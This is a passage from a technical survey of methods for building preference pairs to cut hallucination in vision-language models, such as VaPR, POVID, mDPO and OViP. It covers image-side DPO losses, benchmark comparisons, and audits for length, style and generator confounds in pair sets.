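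But a fluent description can still be wrong about the image, and Zhao and colleagues report no hallucination scores for a model trained without the rewriting. Their benchmark results compare models trained with the full method to the same models before that training. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo, MiniGPT-4's accuracy for randomly chosen objects rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. Before training, it had answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, so much of the gain may come from answering "yes" less often. In free descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA 1.5 7B.

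### Changing only the faulty part

Rewriting a whole description can change its style in many places. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues avoided this by having people correct only the faulty segments of a model's answer. If the answer describes seven planes in an image of four, the annotator changes "seven" to "four" and leaves the rest alone. The corrected text is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. The two share most of their wording, so the learning signal comes mainly from the corrected segments.

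The main drawback is the cost of human work. Length can also become a confound again, because an annotator who deletes a false claim makes the chosen answer shorter.

POVID automates the editing, but adds errors instead of removing them. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's fine-tuning data and kept the existing answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V inserted errors into these answers to produce the rejected ones. In descriptions, it could add objects that often appear with those in the photo, change how objects relate to each other, or change attributes such as colour. For reasoning questions, it put errors into the reasoning, sometimes without changing the final answer.

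In one example, GPT-4V adds fishing poles to a description of two men in a small boat, describes one man as fishing, and mentions the poles again in the last sentence. These edits lengthen the description from 89 words to 107. An editor that adds objects will tend to make the rejected answer longer unless it also removes something.

POVID's second source of rejected text is the model itself. During training, the program adds noise to the photo and asks the model for its most probable next token at each position:

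$$y^n_{l,i} = \arg\max_{v}\; \pi_\theta(v \mid x^n, y_{w,<i})$$

Here $x^n$ is the input with the noisy photo, $v$ ranges over the possible tokens, and $y_{w,<i}$ is the part of the chosen answer before position $i$. Suppose the chosen answer reads "there are a knife and a plate". With enough noise, the model may give "fork" a higher probability than "plate", because knives and forks often appear together in its training data. If the photo is too noisy, the model starts to write about pixels.

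The model predicts each token from the preceding part of the chosen answer, so the two texts have the same number of tokens and mostly overlap. This controls length almost perfectly. It controls wording less well, because the method also rejects a harmless synonym if the model assigns it a higher probability than the word in the chosen answer.

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, also provoke a model's own errors, in three ways. The first removes the parts of the image the model pays most attention to. The second places false statements about the image before the question. The third is for long descriptions, where hallucinations become more common towards the end. It cuts the last two sentences from a good description of over 300 tokens and has the model continue from there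 in three rounds.

At first, the model tended to write short, vague endings, which would have identified the rejected answers. Fu and colleagues added a phrase prompting the model to continue in detail. This addresses the short endings, although three rounds of continuation could also produce more text than the two sentences they replace. The chosen and rejected answers share the same beginning, which cancels out of the DPO loss.

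### How VaPR edits an answer

Wadhawan and colleagues designed VaPR to keep the edits as small as the task allows. Its three-stage pipeline builds 30,000 pairs from correct answers in LLaVA's fine-tuning set of 665,000 examples.

The first stage drops text-only tasks, multiple-choice questions, requests for an object's coordinates, and questions about reading text in images, leaving about 270,000 examples.

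The second stage sorts them by keywords in the instruction. "Many" or "count" indicates a counting question, "where" a spatial one, and a first word such as "is" or "does" a yes-or-no question. An instruction that matches several categories goes into a mixed category, and one that matches none is classed as a question about objects. The pipeline then samples from ten categories, the largest of which is counting, with 16.7% of the pairs.

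In the original data, "yes" is a far more common answer to yes/no questions than "no", so VaPR samples equal numbers of both. Favoring "yes" regardless of the photo then gives a model no advantage.

In the third stage, GPT-4o edits the correct answer into a wrong one. It gets the instruction, the answer and a category-specific prompt, but not the image. Wadhawan and colleagues chose a text editor because language models handle text more reliably than multimodal models handle images. They used a separate prompt for each category because a general prompt often led to irrelevant changes or extra words.

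One of their examples asks how many people are visible near a truck. The word "many" puts it in the counting category. The correct answer says there are four people near the truck, three standing in front of it and another in the background. GPT-4o is instructed to change only the counts, keep them realistic and otherwise stay very close to the original. It changes "four" to "six" and "three" to "five". The second change keeps the total consistent, since five people in front and one in the background make six. Everything else stays the same, including the number of words.

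For the four planes, the edit is even smaller: "There are six planes visible in the image." The number is the only difference a model can use to lower its loss on this pair.

GPT-4o's edits could still introduce a confound if, for example, it changed most counts to "seven", because that word would then be a sign of a rejected answer. For colours and counts, VaPR therefore keeps a penalty list of GPT-4o's most-used substitutes, updates it after every ten edits and forbids the words on it. In the truck example, the list contains "two" and "seven". If an edit uses a forbidden word, GPT-4o tries again once, and after a second failure the example goes back into the pool for a later run.

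Long descriptions take two calls to GPT-4o. In the first, GPT-4o lists the details it could change, such as the colour of a jet or the height of the buildings behind it. The program picks 50% to 75% of them at random, and GPT-4o changes those in the second call. For long descriptions, the penalty list covers kinds of detail, so that the edits don't all concern colour.

Some of VaPR's edits are large. In one pair, the correct answer (15 words) says that a skier has tucked his poles under his arms, while the edited answer (25 words) describes how each pole points outward from his body. Across the whole set, however, VaPR's pairs are closer in wording and length than those of HA-DPO, POVID, RLAIF-V or CSR.

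### The human check and an open editor

To check the edits, three annotators reviewed each of 500 pairs drawn from all ten categories. Given the image, the instruction and both answers, they judged whether the rejected answer was a proper hard negative or too similar in meaning to the chosen one. They accepted 97% of the pairs, and their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). If the 97% rate holds for the full set, about 900 of the 30,000 pairs lack a clearly wrong rejected answer, though sampling error alone makes anything from 450 to 1,350 plausible.

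This is a good result for the labels, but it gives no information about style. Wadhawan and colleagues measured length and similarity of wording separately, and told the annotators to ignore both and judge only content. The annotators also included some of the paper's authors, who knew what the method was meant to achieve.

The method doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Wadhawan and colleagues repeated the editing for 10,000 examples with Qwen3-32B, an open language model from 2025. Its edits were somewhat larger, with an average length gap of 6 tokens instead of 3, but models trained on them still reached 99% of the performance of models trained on GPT-4o's edits of the same examples. Generating data with GPT-4o was also cheap, at about $300, or roughly one cent per pair.

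### Can a model learn to spot the edit?

The main worry about edited pairs is that reward models learn to distinguish edited text from original text. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection in the DT2IT-MRM paper against methods that inject errors, including POVID.

They cite earlier work for the claim, and their own ablations don't test it. But when they cleaned POVID, RLAIF-V and VLFeedback and added all three to their training data, overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.0%. The result doesn't isolate POVID's contribution, but it suggests that edited pairs aren't useless for reward models, at least as part of a larger mix.

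HA-DPO provides the best evidence for the objection. MiniGPT-4 degenerated when GPT-4's corrections were on only one side of the preference pairs, but not when both sides were in GPT-4's prose. The CSR comparison of GPT-4's edits with LLaVA's own bad answers also supports the objection, but more weakly, because it involved no training.

Editing both answers in a pair answers part of the objection. For yes/no questions, VaPR has GPT-4o write out both answers as full sentences, such as "No, the man would not score a touchdown" and "Yes, the man would score a touchdown." Because the same model writes both sentences, and "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, neither the phrasing nor the first word indicates which answer is correct.

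However, an edit can also leave a trace in the content. When VaPR's editor turns black couches orange, or a white living room turquoise, a model can guess which answer is original from how couches and living rooms usually look. The penalty list prevents any single colour from becoming a cue, but it may make unusual colours in general a cue. In one illustration, the list forbids ten colours, including black, green and yellow, and GPT-4o turns an orange, blue and silver train into a pink, turquoise and white one. Having GPT-4 rewrite both answers would not remove this cue, because a faithful rewrite keeps the colours.

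Other edits make the wrong answer the more usual one. One photo shows a toilet in the middle of the woods, and the edited answer puts it in the corner of a bathroom. A model that relied on what is usual would pick the wrong answer, so such pairs are especially useful for penalising guesses made without the image. The prompts only require changes to be realistic, so whether these pairs balance out the turquoise living rooms would have to be measured.

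Another partial remedy, which seems easy to try, would be to have the same editor correct wrong answers and corrupt right ones equally often. Corrected answers go on the chosen side, as in RLHF-V, and corrupted answers go on the rejected side, as in POVID, so traces of editing would no longer predict the label. Unusual claims would still be more common on the rejected side, though, and the editor might leave different traces when it corrects than when it corrupts.

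### Are these the errors the model makes?

An editor may also insert errors that the model being trained would never make. VaPR's editor, GPT-4o, has no access to the image or to that model, so its edits can't reflect whether LLaVA tends to count five planes or seven.

The choice of error in the rejected answer could matter a lot. Suppose that, after "There are", a model gives the correct word "four" a probability of 55%, "five" 40%, "nine" 1% and other words 4%. At the first word where the two answers differ, DPO raises the chosen word's score and lowers the rejected word's score by the same amount. If training makes "four" ten times more likely and the rejected word ten times less likely, relative to all other words, the probability of "five" falls from 40% to about 7% when the rejected word is "nine", and to below 1% when it is "five". Rejecting "nine" still helps a lot, because training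 also raises "four", but it leaves "five" about ten times as likely as rejecting "five" directly would.

POVID's ablation allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with GPT-4V's inserted errors, with the model's own errors on noisy photos, and with both:

| Source of the rejected answers | Descriptions with a false object | Object mentions that are false |
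|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8% | 12.7% |
| Errors inserted by GPT-4V | 39.6% | 6.3% |
| The model's errors on noisy photos | 50.4% | 9.6% |
| Both | 31.8% | 5.4% |

Inserted errors helped more than the model's own, which counts against the idea that inserted errors are mostly irrelevant. But adding the model's own errors brought a further gain, so the two sources aren't interchangeable. The comparison is slightly uneven because, in the full recipe, the stage with inserted errors runs for three epochs (passes through the data), while adding noisy photos takes only one. Noise may also cause mistakes that the model wouldn't make with a clear photo.

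VaPR's results suggest the same thing. Models trained on its pairs did better than models trained on pairs of their own answers to the same 10,000 prompts, although a fifth of the own-answer pairs were duplicates.

Fu and colleagues have the strongest results for a model's own errors. Training on about 22,000 pairs cut the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions with a false object from 51.2% to 16.6%. On AMBER, the share of annotated objects that its descriptions mention fell only from 51.8% to 50.2%, so the model didn't simply learn to say less. But training only on the pairs with false statements before the question left the share of descriptions with a false object at 51.2%, so it evidently matters how developers provoke the errors.

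These pairs also have a clear authorship confound. LLaVA wrote the whole rejected answer in most pairs and the end of the rejected answer in the long-description pairs, while the chosen answers come from stronger models, mostly GPT-4V. The large improvement shows that such a confound doesn't prevent a model from learning about content, but not how much more the model would improve if the rejected answers contained the same errors and matched the chosen answers in style.

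Wadhawan and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by using a model's own confident answers as the chosen ones and editing them to produce the rejected ones. This would bring the chosen answers closer to the model's own writing, but the errors would still come from the editor. A developer could also have the editor propose several wrong versions and keep the one to which the model in training assigns the highest probability. That would favour mistakes the model is likely to make and leave fewer improbable words that mark an answer as edited. However, the most probable version may still be correct, as when "several planes" replaces "four planes", so each selected edit would need another check against the image.

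## Keeping the text fixed and changing the image

Even a one-word edit to a response can leave traces of who or what made it. A third family of methods avoids this by using the same response on both sides of a pair and changing the image. The chosen side has the photo that the response describes, and the rejected side has a different image. DT2IT-MRM and POVID also alter images, but they do so to get a worse response from the model, whereas these methods use the altered image in the rejected side. Length, wording and author are the same on both sides, so a classifier given only the text can do no better than guess.

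### The image-side loss

*mDPO* (2024) proposes such pairs as a remedy for what it calls the unconditional preference problem, in which a model trained on multimodal preference pairs overlooks the image. To write down the loss, split the input $x$ into an image $m$ and a prompt $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(m) - h(m'))\big)\big], \qquad h(m) = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)$$

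Here $m$ is the original image, $m'$ is the altered one, and $y_w$ is the chosen response from an ordinary preference pair. The quantity $h(m)$ measures how much training has changed the log-probability of that response when the model gets image $m$. The loss falls when the response gains more probability with the original image than with the altered one.

Take the caption "There are four planes visible in the image" and two images, the full photo and a crop that shows only two of the planes. The table gives invented probabilities for the caption under the reference model and under two trained models, with $\beta = 0.1$:

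| | Reference model | Model that counts planes | Model that just likes the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption's probability with the full photo | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Caption's probability with the crop | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Image-side loss | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The last model has doubled the caption's probability with both images, so the two changes cancel and the loss is unchanged. With an ordinary text pair, the same bias toward the caption's wording would have lowered the loss.

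The loss depends only on the difference, so it can also fall while the right answer becomes less likely. If the caption's probability dropped to 15% with the full photo and 2% with the crop, the loss would be 0.63, even though the model would give the correct count less often. mDPO adds an anchor term that pushes up the probability of the chosen response. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this term in its own version of the method and found that it consistently increased hallucination and weakened general ability, contrary to *mDPO*'s finding. It is therefore unclear whether the anchor is worth including.

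Developers normally add the image-side loss to the ordinary DPO loss on text pairs. The image-side loss doesn't directly reward the chosen text's style, but the ordinary DPO loss still does, so developers need to remove style confounds from the text pairs as carefully as before.

There is also a smaller leak in the image-side half. The rescaling term $Z(x)$, which drops out of ordinary DPO, doesn't cancel here because the two inputs differ. A general taste for some style can therefore lower the loss if the reference model writes differently about the two images. Suppose it gives short answers 30% of the time for the full photo and 70% of the time for the crop, which has less in it to describe. Training then multiplies the weight of every short answer by $e$ and rescales. A short caption's probability grows by a factor of 1.79 with the photo but only 1.23 with the crop, where most of the competing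 answers are short too and get the same boost. That gives the photo a lead of

$$h(m) - h(m') = \ln(1.79/1.23) \approx 0.37$$

without any check of the caption. In a text pair with a short chosen answer and a long rejected one, the same taste would produce a lead of 1. So this shortcut is weaker, but identical texts don't close it completely. Developers can limit it by choosing altered images that call for about as much description as the originals.

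### Where the second image comes from

The easiest way to get a second image is to crop the first at random, as *mDPO* does, but the crop may not make the caption false. If it removes only a strip of sky, all four planes are still in view, and training lowers the probability of a true caption. A crop that removes nearly everything does make the caption false, but the model can then reject the caption without counting the planes. Adding noise involves the same trade-off.

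Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, look for a second photo that resembles the first. Their pipeline uses the similar photo twice, to write the rejected text and to serve as the rejected image:

1. A strong multimodal model writes the chosen response for one of 11,000 images.
2. GPT-4o mini blanks out the words for objects, attributes and relations.
3. A search compares the image with all others in the training set and ranks the most similar ones.
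4. The model being trained fills in the blanks while looking at the most similar image. If the result is too close in meaning to the chosen response, it tries again with the next image.
5. The completed text becomes the rejected response in a text pair, and the image that produced it becomes $m'$ in the image-side loss.

The image-side formula is otherwise the same as mDPO's. Xing and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to check that the retrieved photos were close but not equivalent to the originals. Descriptions of the original photos scored 0.278 on average with the originals, 0.238 with the retrieved photos and 0.069 with random photos.

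The retrieved photos are hard negatives, but some are so similar to the originals that the chosen response may describe them just as well. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen response describes a man and his dog on a beach, "either jogging or walking along the shoreline". The version the model wrote from the similar photo also has them on a beach, walking or standing. If the man in the second photo is walking, both descriptions are correct for it. The similarity check in step 4 compares only the two texts, so it can't show whether they differ because the photos do or because the model made something up. A labeller that checks the chosen response against the retrieved photo would catch such cases.

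OViP generates the second image from the model's own mistakes. During training, the model writes 16 answers to a question, and a language model scores each one against a reference answer. Each pair consists of a good answer and a bad one with a large gap between their scores. Another language model then lists what the bad answer gets wrong, such as an object, a colour or a position, and uses the list to write a prompt for an image generator. If a photo shows four planes and LLaVA reports seven, the prompt describes seven planes. The correct answer, "four", should then be more probable with the real photo than with the generated picture.

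OViP targets the model's current errors and repeats the process as those errors change. It also needs an image generator that can follow the prompt, but generators often get counts wrong. If a picture happens to show four planes, training would again penalize a correct caption. When all 16 answers are bad, OViP uses the reference answer as the chosen one, which brings an authorship cue back into the text pair but not the image pair.

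### What the methods gained

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with several methods on the same data of about 8,700 examples. The last column adds up the changes in accuracy on four general benchmarks:

| Training | AMBER: false object mentions (lower is better) | AMBER: Cover (higher is better) | Object HalBench, response level (lower is better) | General benchmarks, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
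| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% | – |
| DPO on text pairs | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.6% | −3.9 points |
| mDPO | 3.4% | 48.6% | 25.5% | −3.1 points |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 33.2% | +0.9 points |

mDPO beat plain DPO only slightly, and the advantage wasn't consistent. With the 13B version of LLaVA, mDPO's rate on Object HalBench was lower than DPO's (21.8% against 25.0%), but it made more false object mentions on AMBER (3.9% against 3.6%). Xing and colleagues also tested a released mDPO model based on LLaVA 1.5 7B. Compared with the untrained model, it gained 1.5 points on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and lost 5.1 on LLaVA-Bench, which has open-ended questions.

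OViP's answers mention more false objects than plain DPO's, but they also cover more of what is in the photo, and the model improves slightly on general benchmarks instead of getting worse. Liu and colleagues argue that leaving things out is also a form of hallucination. That stretches the word, but their underlying point is fair, because much of the apparent gain from other methods may come from saying less.

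The table compares whole methods, and OViP differs from the DPO run in more than the image, so an ablation better isolates the effect of the image-side loss. Without that loss, the average rating on MMHal-Bench fell from 2.35 to 2.06. A combined score for correctness and coverage on AMBER descriptions fell from 65.4 to 63.6, and F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 86.6 to 85.9. With only the image-side loss, the score for descriptions was 66.6, higher than with both losses, but the MMHal-Bench rating was just 2.12. The model evidently learns somewhat different things from the two losses. When Liu and colleagues started from a model already trained with DPO, the image-side loss again improved the MMHal-Bench rating, from 2.40 to 2.70, but F1 on the yes/no questions was about a point lower with it than without.

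OViP's printed image loss is more elaborate than mDPO's. It compares the right image with no image, and no image with the wrong image:

$$\beta_1\,\big(h(m) - h(\varnothing)\big) + \beta_2\,\big(h(\varnothing) - h(m')\big)$$

where $h(\varnothing)$ is the same quantity with the image left out. But the experiments set both weights to 0.1, so the no-image terms cancel and the simpler loss remains. Any advantage over mDPO must therefore come from the pictures, the online sampling or the missing anchor term.

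The choice of picture made a fairly small difference in OViP. On an index that combines its five hallucination benchmarks, pictures of the model's own errors, generated during training, scored 10.9. Random crops, which need no image generator, scored 9.8, and pictures generated in advance scored 9.2.

The most useful comparison for RE-ALIGN is between its full loss and DPO on the same text pairs. Adding the image-side loss raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's score on ScienceQA from 66.3 to 68.1. On POPE, which asks yes/no questions about objects, scores changed by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.1 points across the benchmark's three ways of picking absent objects. These changes are too small to support Xing and colleagues' claim of a significant improvement on hallucination benchmarks. The models trained with image-side loss weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have identical scores to two decimal places on all five measures.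 Three separate training runs are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the table may contain a copying error.

The image-side loss seems to help modestly. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model. RE-ALIGN also raised the POPE scores of Janus-Pro-7B, a 2025 model, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, but that result is for the whole method, not the image-side loss alone.

### When the image gives away the label

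With the text fixed, any systematic difference between the original and altered images could reveal which one is preferred. Noise is an obvious example, but crops can also cut objects off at the edge or look blurred after enlargement, and generated images may have odd textures, lighting or hands. In OViP, every right image is a real photo and every wrong one comes from an image generator, so knowing which image is generated is enough to label every pair correctly. The same problem occurs in text when one model writes all the rejected answers.

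If a model learns to halve the probability of any caption when the picture looks generated, the real photo gains a log-probability lead of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in every pair. Learning to count planes helps only with pairs about counts, so training can favour the artefacts over the content, as it can favour recurring style cues in text pairs.

A model that has learned to prefer short answers gives them to every user, whereas one that has learned to discount generated images behaves as before on ordinary photos. The training is then mostly wasted, and it harms users who upload generated images, or noisy or cropped ones if those were the rejected images. A hallucination benchmark made of clean photos wouldn't detect this harm.

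OViP's results suggest that generator artefacts don't prevent a model from learning about content. Images generated during training worked better than images generated in advance, even though both should have similar artefacts. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the training signal went into recognising generated images.

Developers can balance the cue in at least two ways. They can process both images alike, for example by cropping both, with one crop that keeps all four planes and one that cuts off two. They can also pair the images with two captions, so that each image is right for one and wrong for the other. Given a real photo of four planes and a generated picture of seven, the model should assign "four planes" a higher probability with the photo and "seven planes" a higher probability with the generated picture. A model that lowers every caption's probability on generated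 pictures then loses as much on the second caption as it gains on the first. This method is especially easy when developers retrieve the images, because both are real photos from the same collection and already have captions.

### Real photos against generated images

*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) includes an image-generation experiment that shows how to test for an image confound. The prompt is a caption and the model's response is an image. Both images in a pair have the same caption, and DPO should make the better image more probable.

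In the first version of the data, the chosen image was a real COCO photo and the rejected one was an image Janus-Pro-7B generated from the photo's caption. CLIP scored both images against the caption, and pairs were kept only if the real photo matched better. This left 288 of about 400 pairs, and picking the real photo gives the right label in all of them. The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes every pair that could have been a counterexample to this rule.

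Training on these pairs did not improve how well the generated images matched their prompts. The average CLIP score went from 26.87 to 26.74, well within the margin of error. The model may have learned about camera noise and lighting from the real photos instead of what the caption asks for. To test this, the study repeated the training with 153 pairs in which Janus-Pro had generated both images, at different temperatures. The score changed by −0.16, which was also a null result.

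This makes the mismatch between real and generated images an unlikely explanation for the failure. It doesn't show that such a mismatch is harmless, because the model hardly learned anything from either kind of pair. With real photos as the chosen images, the loss ended at 0.691, close to the $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ of a model that can't tell chosen images from rejected ones. The paper attributes this to Janus-Pro representing an image as 576 separate tokens, whose individual probabilities carry little information about the quality of the whole image. Janus-Pro uses a different encoder to read images, so a cue that was useless here could still be easy to detect in a method like OViP.

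The repeat could also have had its own confound. If images generated at a low temperature usually matched the caption better, their smoother look would predict the label. Generating both images at the same temperature with different seeds would avoid this, for the same reason it works for text.

The design is worth copying for models that do learn. If the loss falls quickly on pairs with one real and one generated image but slowly on pairs with two generated images, the model is probably using generation artefacts to tell the images apart. A benchmark gain that appears only when training on pairs with a real image would be harder to interpret, because real photos may also be better examples.

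### Turning image preferences into statements

People have already compared large numbers of generated images, usually by picking the better of two images for the same prompt. A reward model for text answers can't use these labels directly, because its job is to score text. An earlier system, Omni-Reward, got around this by swapping input and output. It treats the image as the input and the prompt as the response, and trains the reward model to score the prompt higher with the preferred image:

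$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(I_c, p) - r(I_r, p)\big)\big]$$

Here $I_c$ is the preferred image, $I_r$ is the other one, and $p$ is the prompt. Like mDPO's pairs, this has one text and two images.

For DT2IT-MRM, Zhang and colleagues put both images into the input, together with the prompt and an instruction to compare them. The two responses are now statements about the images. If people preferred the first image, "Image 1 is better than Image 2" is the chosen response and "Image 2 is better than Image 1" is the rejected one. The loss becomes

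$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(X, y_w) - r(X, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $X$ contains both images, the prompt and the instruction.

The texts are no longer identical, but they have the same words and the same length. The order of the images must be random. If the preferred image always came first, "Image 1 is better than Image 2" would always be right, and the reward model could learn to prefer that sentence without looking at either image. With random order, each statement is right about half the time.

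To compare the formats, Zhang and colleagues converted the same 50,000 image preferences both ways and trained a reward model on each version:

| Format | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Reward: same text, one image per side | 46.0% | 55.0% | 47.6% | 53.0% |
| DT2IT-MRM: both images, opposite statements | 56.5% | 65.0% | 59.4% | 63.1% |

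The new format gains at least 10 points on each benchmark. The old one was barely better than guessing overall, and worse than guessing on two of the three. The text doesn't predict the label in either format, so removing a text confound can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two answers about the same input, and only the new format trains the reward model on that kind of comparison. In Omni-Reward's version, the "response" is a request for a picture, and the reward model never chooses between two texts.

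Image preferences work better as a supplement to pairs of real answers than as a replacement for them. Adding 133,000 of the reformulated pairs to DT2IT-MRM's 337,000 text pairs raised overall accuracy from 78.7% to 79.4%, and part of that gain may come from having more data. Random order doesn't balance the style of the images. If one generator made most of the preferred images, a reward model can learn to recognise that generator's style and pick the right statement wherever its image appears, without checking whether the image matches the prompt.

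## Checking a pair set for remaining confounds

None of these construction methods guarantees a set without confounds, so the finished pairs are worth testing. The quickest tests only count words, while the most thorough involve training a reward model without the images.

### Distance and length

Wadhawan and colleagues compared VaPR with four other sets on two measures. The first, word-level edit distance, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The second, the length gap, is the difference between the two responses' token counts.

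In the four-planes example, VaPR's edit from "four" to "six" has a word-level edit distance of 1 and leaves the length unchanged. The paper also gives a rejected answer with a style bias, "Five planes can be seen in the image." It has eight words, like the chosen answer, so a length check doesn't reveal the style difference, but its edit distance is 5 because the sentence is built differently. The answer about white trails has an edit distance of 11 and is ten words longer than the chosen answer.

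| Data set | Edit distance (words) | Average length gap (tokens) | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer | Signed gap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 21% of pairs, by 10 | 79% of pairs, by 1 | +1 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 24%, by 27 | 76%, by 13 | −3 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 41%, by 15 | 59%, by 20 | −6 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 45%, by 17 | 55%, by 14 | 0 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 38%, by 23 | 62%, by 29 | −9 |

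Edit distance grows with text length, so CSR looks worse than it is because all its responses have over 100 tokens. Among responses over 100 tokens, the edit distance is 19 for VaPR, 53 for POVID, 65 for HA-DPO and 76 for RLAIF-V.

A large distance isn't evidence of a confound. RLAIF-V's distance of 62 mostly reflects random variation between samples from the same model. Pairs with a distance of 1 can still contain a perfect cue, for instance if every rejected answer contains the word "six". Wadhawan and colleagues treat the larger distances and gaps in the other sets as signs of bias, but these two measures aren't enough to support that conclusion.

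The direction of the gap is more informative. The signed gap in the last column is the average length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, which follows from the two columns before it:

$$\text{signed gap} = p_c\, l_c - p_r\, l_r$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, and $l_c$ is the average length gap in those pairs. $p_r$ and $l_r$ are the corresponding values for pairs in which the rejected response is longer. For RLAIF-V this gives $0.45 \times 17 - 0.55 \times 14 \approx 0$, as its length filter is meant to ensure. HA-DPO has a similar average gap within pairs, but its chosen responses are about 6 tokens shorter overall, so the shortening in the skiers example was not an isolated case.

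A model that always picked the shorter response would be right in about 55% of pairs for RLAIF-V, 59% for HA-DPO, 62% for CSR and 76% for POVID, if responses of equal length are rare. The overall POVID figure understates the cue for short responses. The rejected response is longer in 90% of pairs when responses have at most 100 tokens, compared with 54% when they are longer. A model can tell from the text which case applies, so the counts should be split by response length and by type of prompt.

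For VaPR, the same rule seems to be right 79% of the time, the highest figure of the five. But many of VaPR's edits, such as "three motorcycles" to "six motorcycles", leave the length unchanged, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts ties. The two shares add to 100%, so ties are either left out or included in one of the groups. They are probably in the "rejected longer" group, because without ties every gap in that group would be at least one token, and a few large edits like the one about the skier's poles would probably pull the average well above one.

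If ties in that group make up a share $t$ of all pairs, picking the shorter response and guessing on ties is right in $79\% - t/2$ of pairs. That is 79% with no ties, 69% if 20% of pairs are ties, and 50% if 58% are.

A rule that also uses the size of the length gap might do better. When VaPR's chosen response is longer, the gap averages 10 tokens, so a model could learn to prefer the longer response when the gap is large and the shorter one when it is small. Testing how well this works requires fitting a classifier to the individual pairs.

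### Signs from the training run

A developer who already plans to run DPO can also check the reference gap from the DPO loss with little extra computation. This gap is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's, both under the reference model. Wadhawan and colleagues used LLaVA 1.5 7B to compute the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in POVID and VaPR. The chosen responses were about equally probable in both datasets, but POVID's rejected responses were much less probable than VaPR's. The researchers attribute this to greater differences in style and length between POVID's chosen and rejected responses.

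Length explains part of the gap. If each token has a probability of about 70%, 13 extra tokens lower the total log-probability by 4.6, even if the wording is ordinary. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect. The rest could come from unusual wording or from the model detecting that the claim is false. Measuring the gap again without the image helps to separate these causes. If LLaVA assigns "seven planes" a low probability because the photo shows four, the gap should shrink without the photo. If the gap stays the same, the text alone explains it.

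The other sign is reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which DPO has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by more than that of the rejected one. It reached 1 quickly with POVID, but rose more slowly with VaPR and stayed below 1. Repetition doesn't explain the difference. Both runs had the same number of steps, but POVID had 17,000 pairs and this version of VaPR had 10,000, so the model saw each POVID pair less often.

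POVID's curve shows that its pairs are easy to tell apart, but not whether style is the reason, because obvious content errors would produce the same curve. A slow curve is also ambiguous. For example, in SIMA, another data set in the comparison, the model writes one answer by always taking the most probable token and another by sampling, then judges the two itself. SIMA's reward accuracy stayed around 50%, and its reference gap was close to zero.

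DPO measures change from the starting point, whatever the gap is there. This casts doubt on Wadhawan and colleagues' argument that a zero gap removes the reference model's restraining influence. Two independent samples from one model have an average gap of zero before labelling, which is desirable. A more likely problem is that the two responses are identical in about 20% of the SIMA pairs. Their contributions to the gradient cancel, so the model learns nothing from these pairs. If the software counts ties as wrong, these pairs also cap reward accuracy at 80%, and an overall accuracy of 50% would mean 62.5% on the remaining pairs. Noisy labels from the model's own judgements could explain much of the remaining shortfall.

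### The EmoPrefer audit

A content-blind probe is a simple classifier that predicts the preference label without using the text or the image. Its inputs might be the lengths of the two responses and the names of the models that wrote them. If the probe predicts the label well, a model could also do so without checking any of the claims in the responses.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such probes in *Style over Substance* to audit EmoPrefer, a set of human preferences between descriptions of the emotions in a video. A person watches a clip and picks the more accurate of two descriptions. The larger release has 2,096 pairs, each labelled by one annotator, and removing the pairs labelled "same" leaves 1,625. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always come from different models.

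The full probe is a logistic regression with 18 inputs. Four describe length: the number of characters in each description, the difference between the two counts and the logarithm of their ratio. The other 14 indicate which of the seven models wrote each description. Yang and colleagues tested the probe with five-fold cross-validation. They compared it with two kinds of trained judge, a 7B text model that gets only the descriptions and a 7B model that also gets video frames and sound.

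Scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 for pairs where the first description won and the F1 for pairs where the second one did, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. The first description won 1,000 of the 1,625 pairs, so always answering "first" would give an accuracy of 61.5% but a weighted F1 of only 46.9.

| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Length-matched (310) | Counter-stereotypical (552) |
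|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator identity | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator identity | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge with 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
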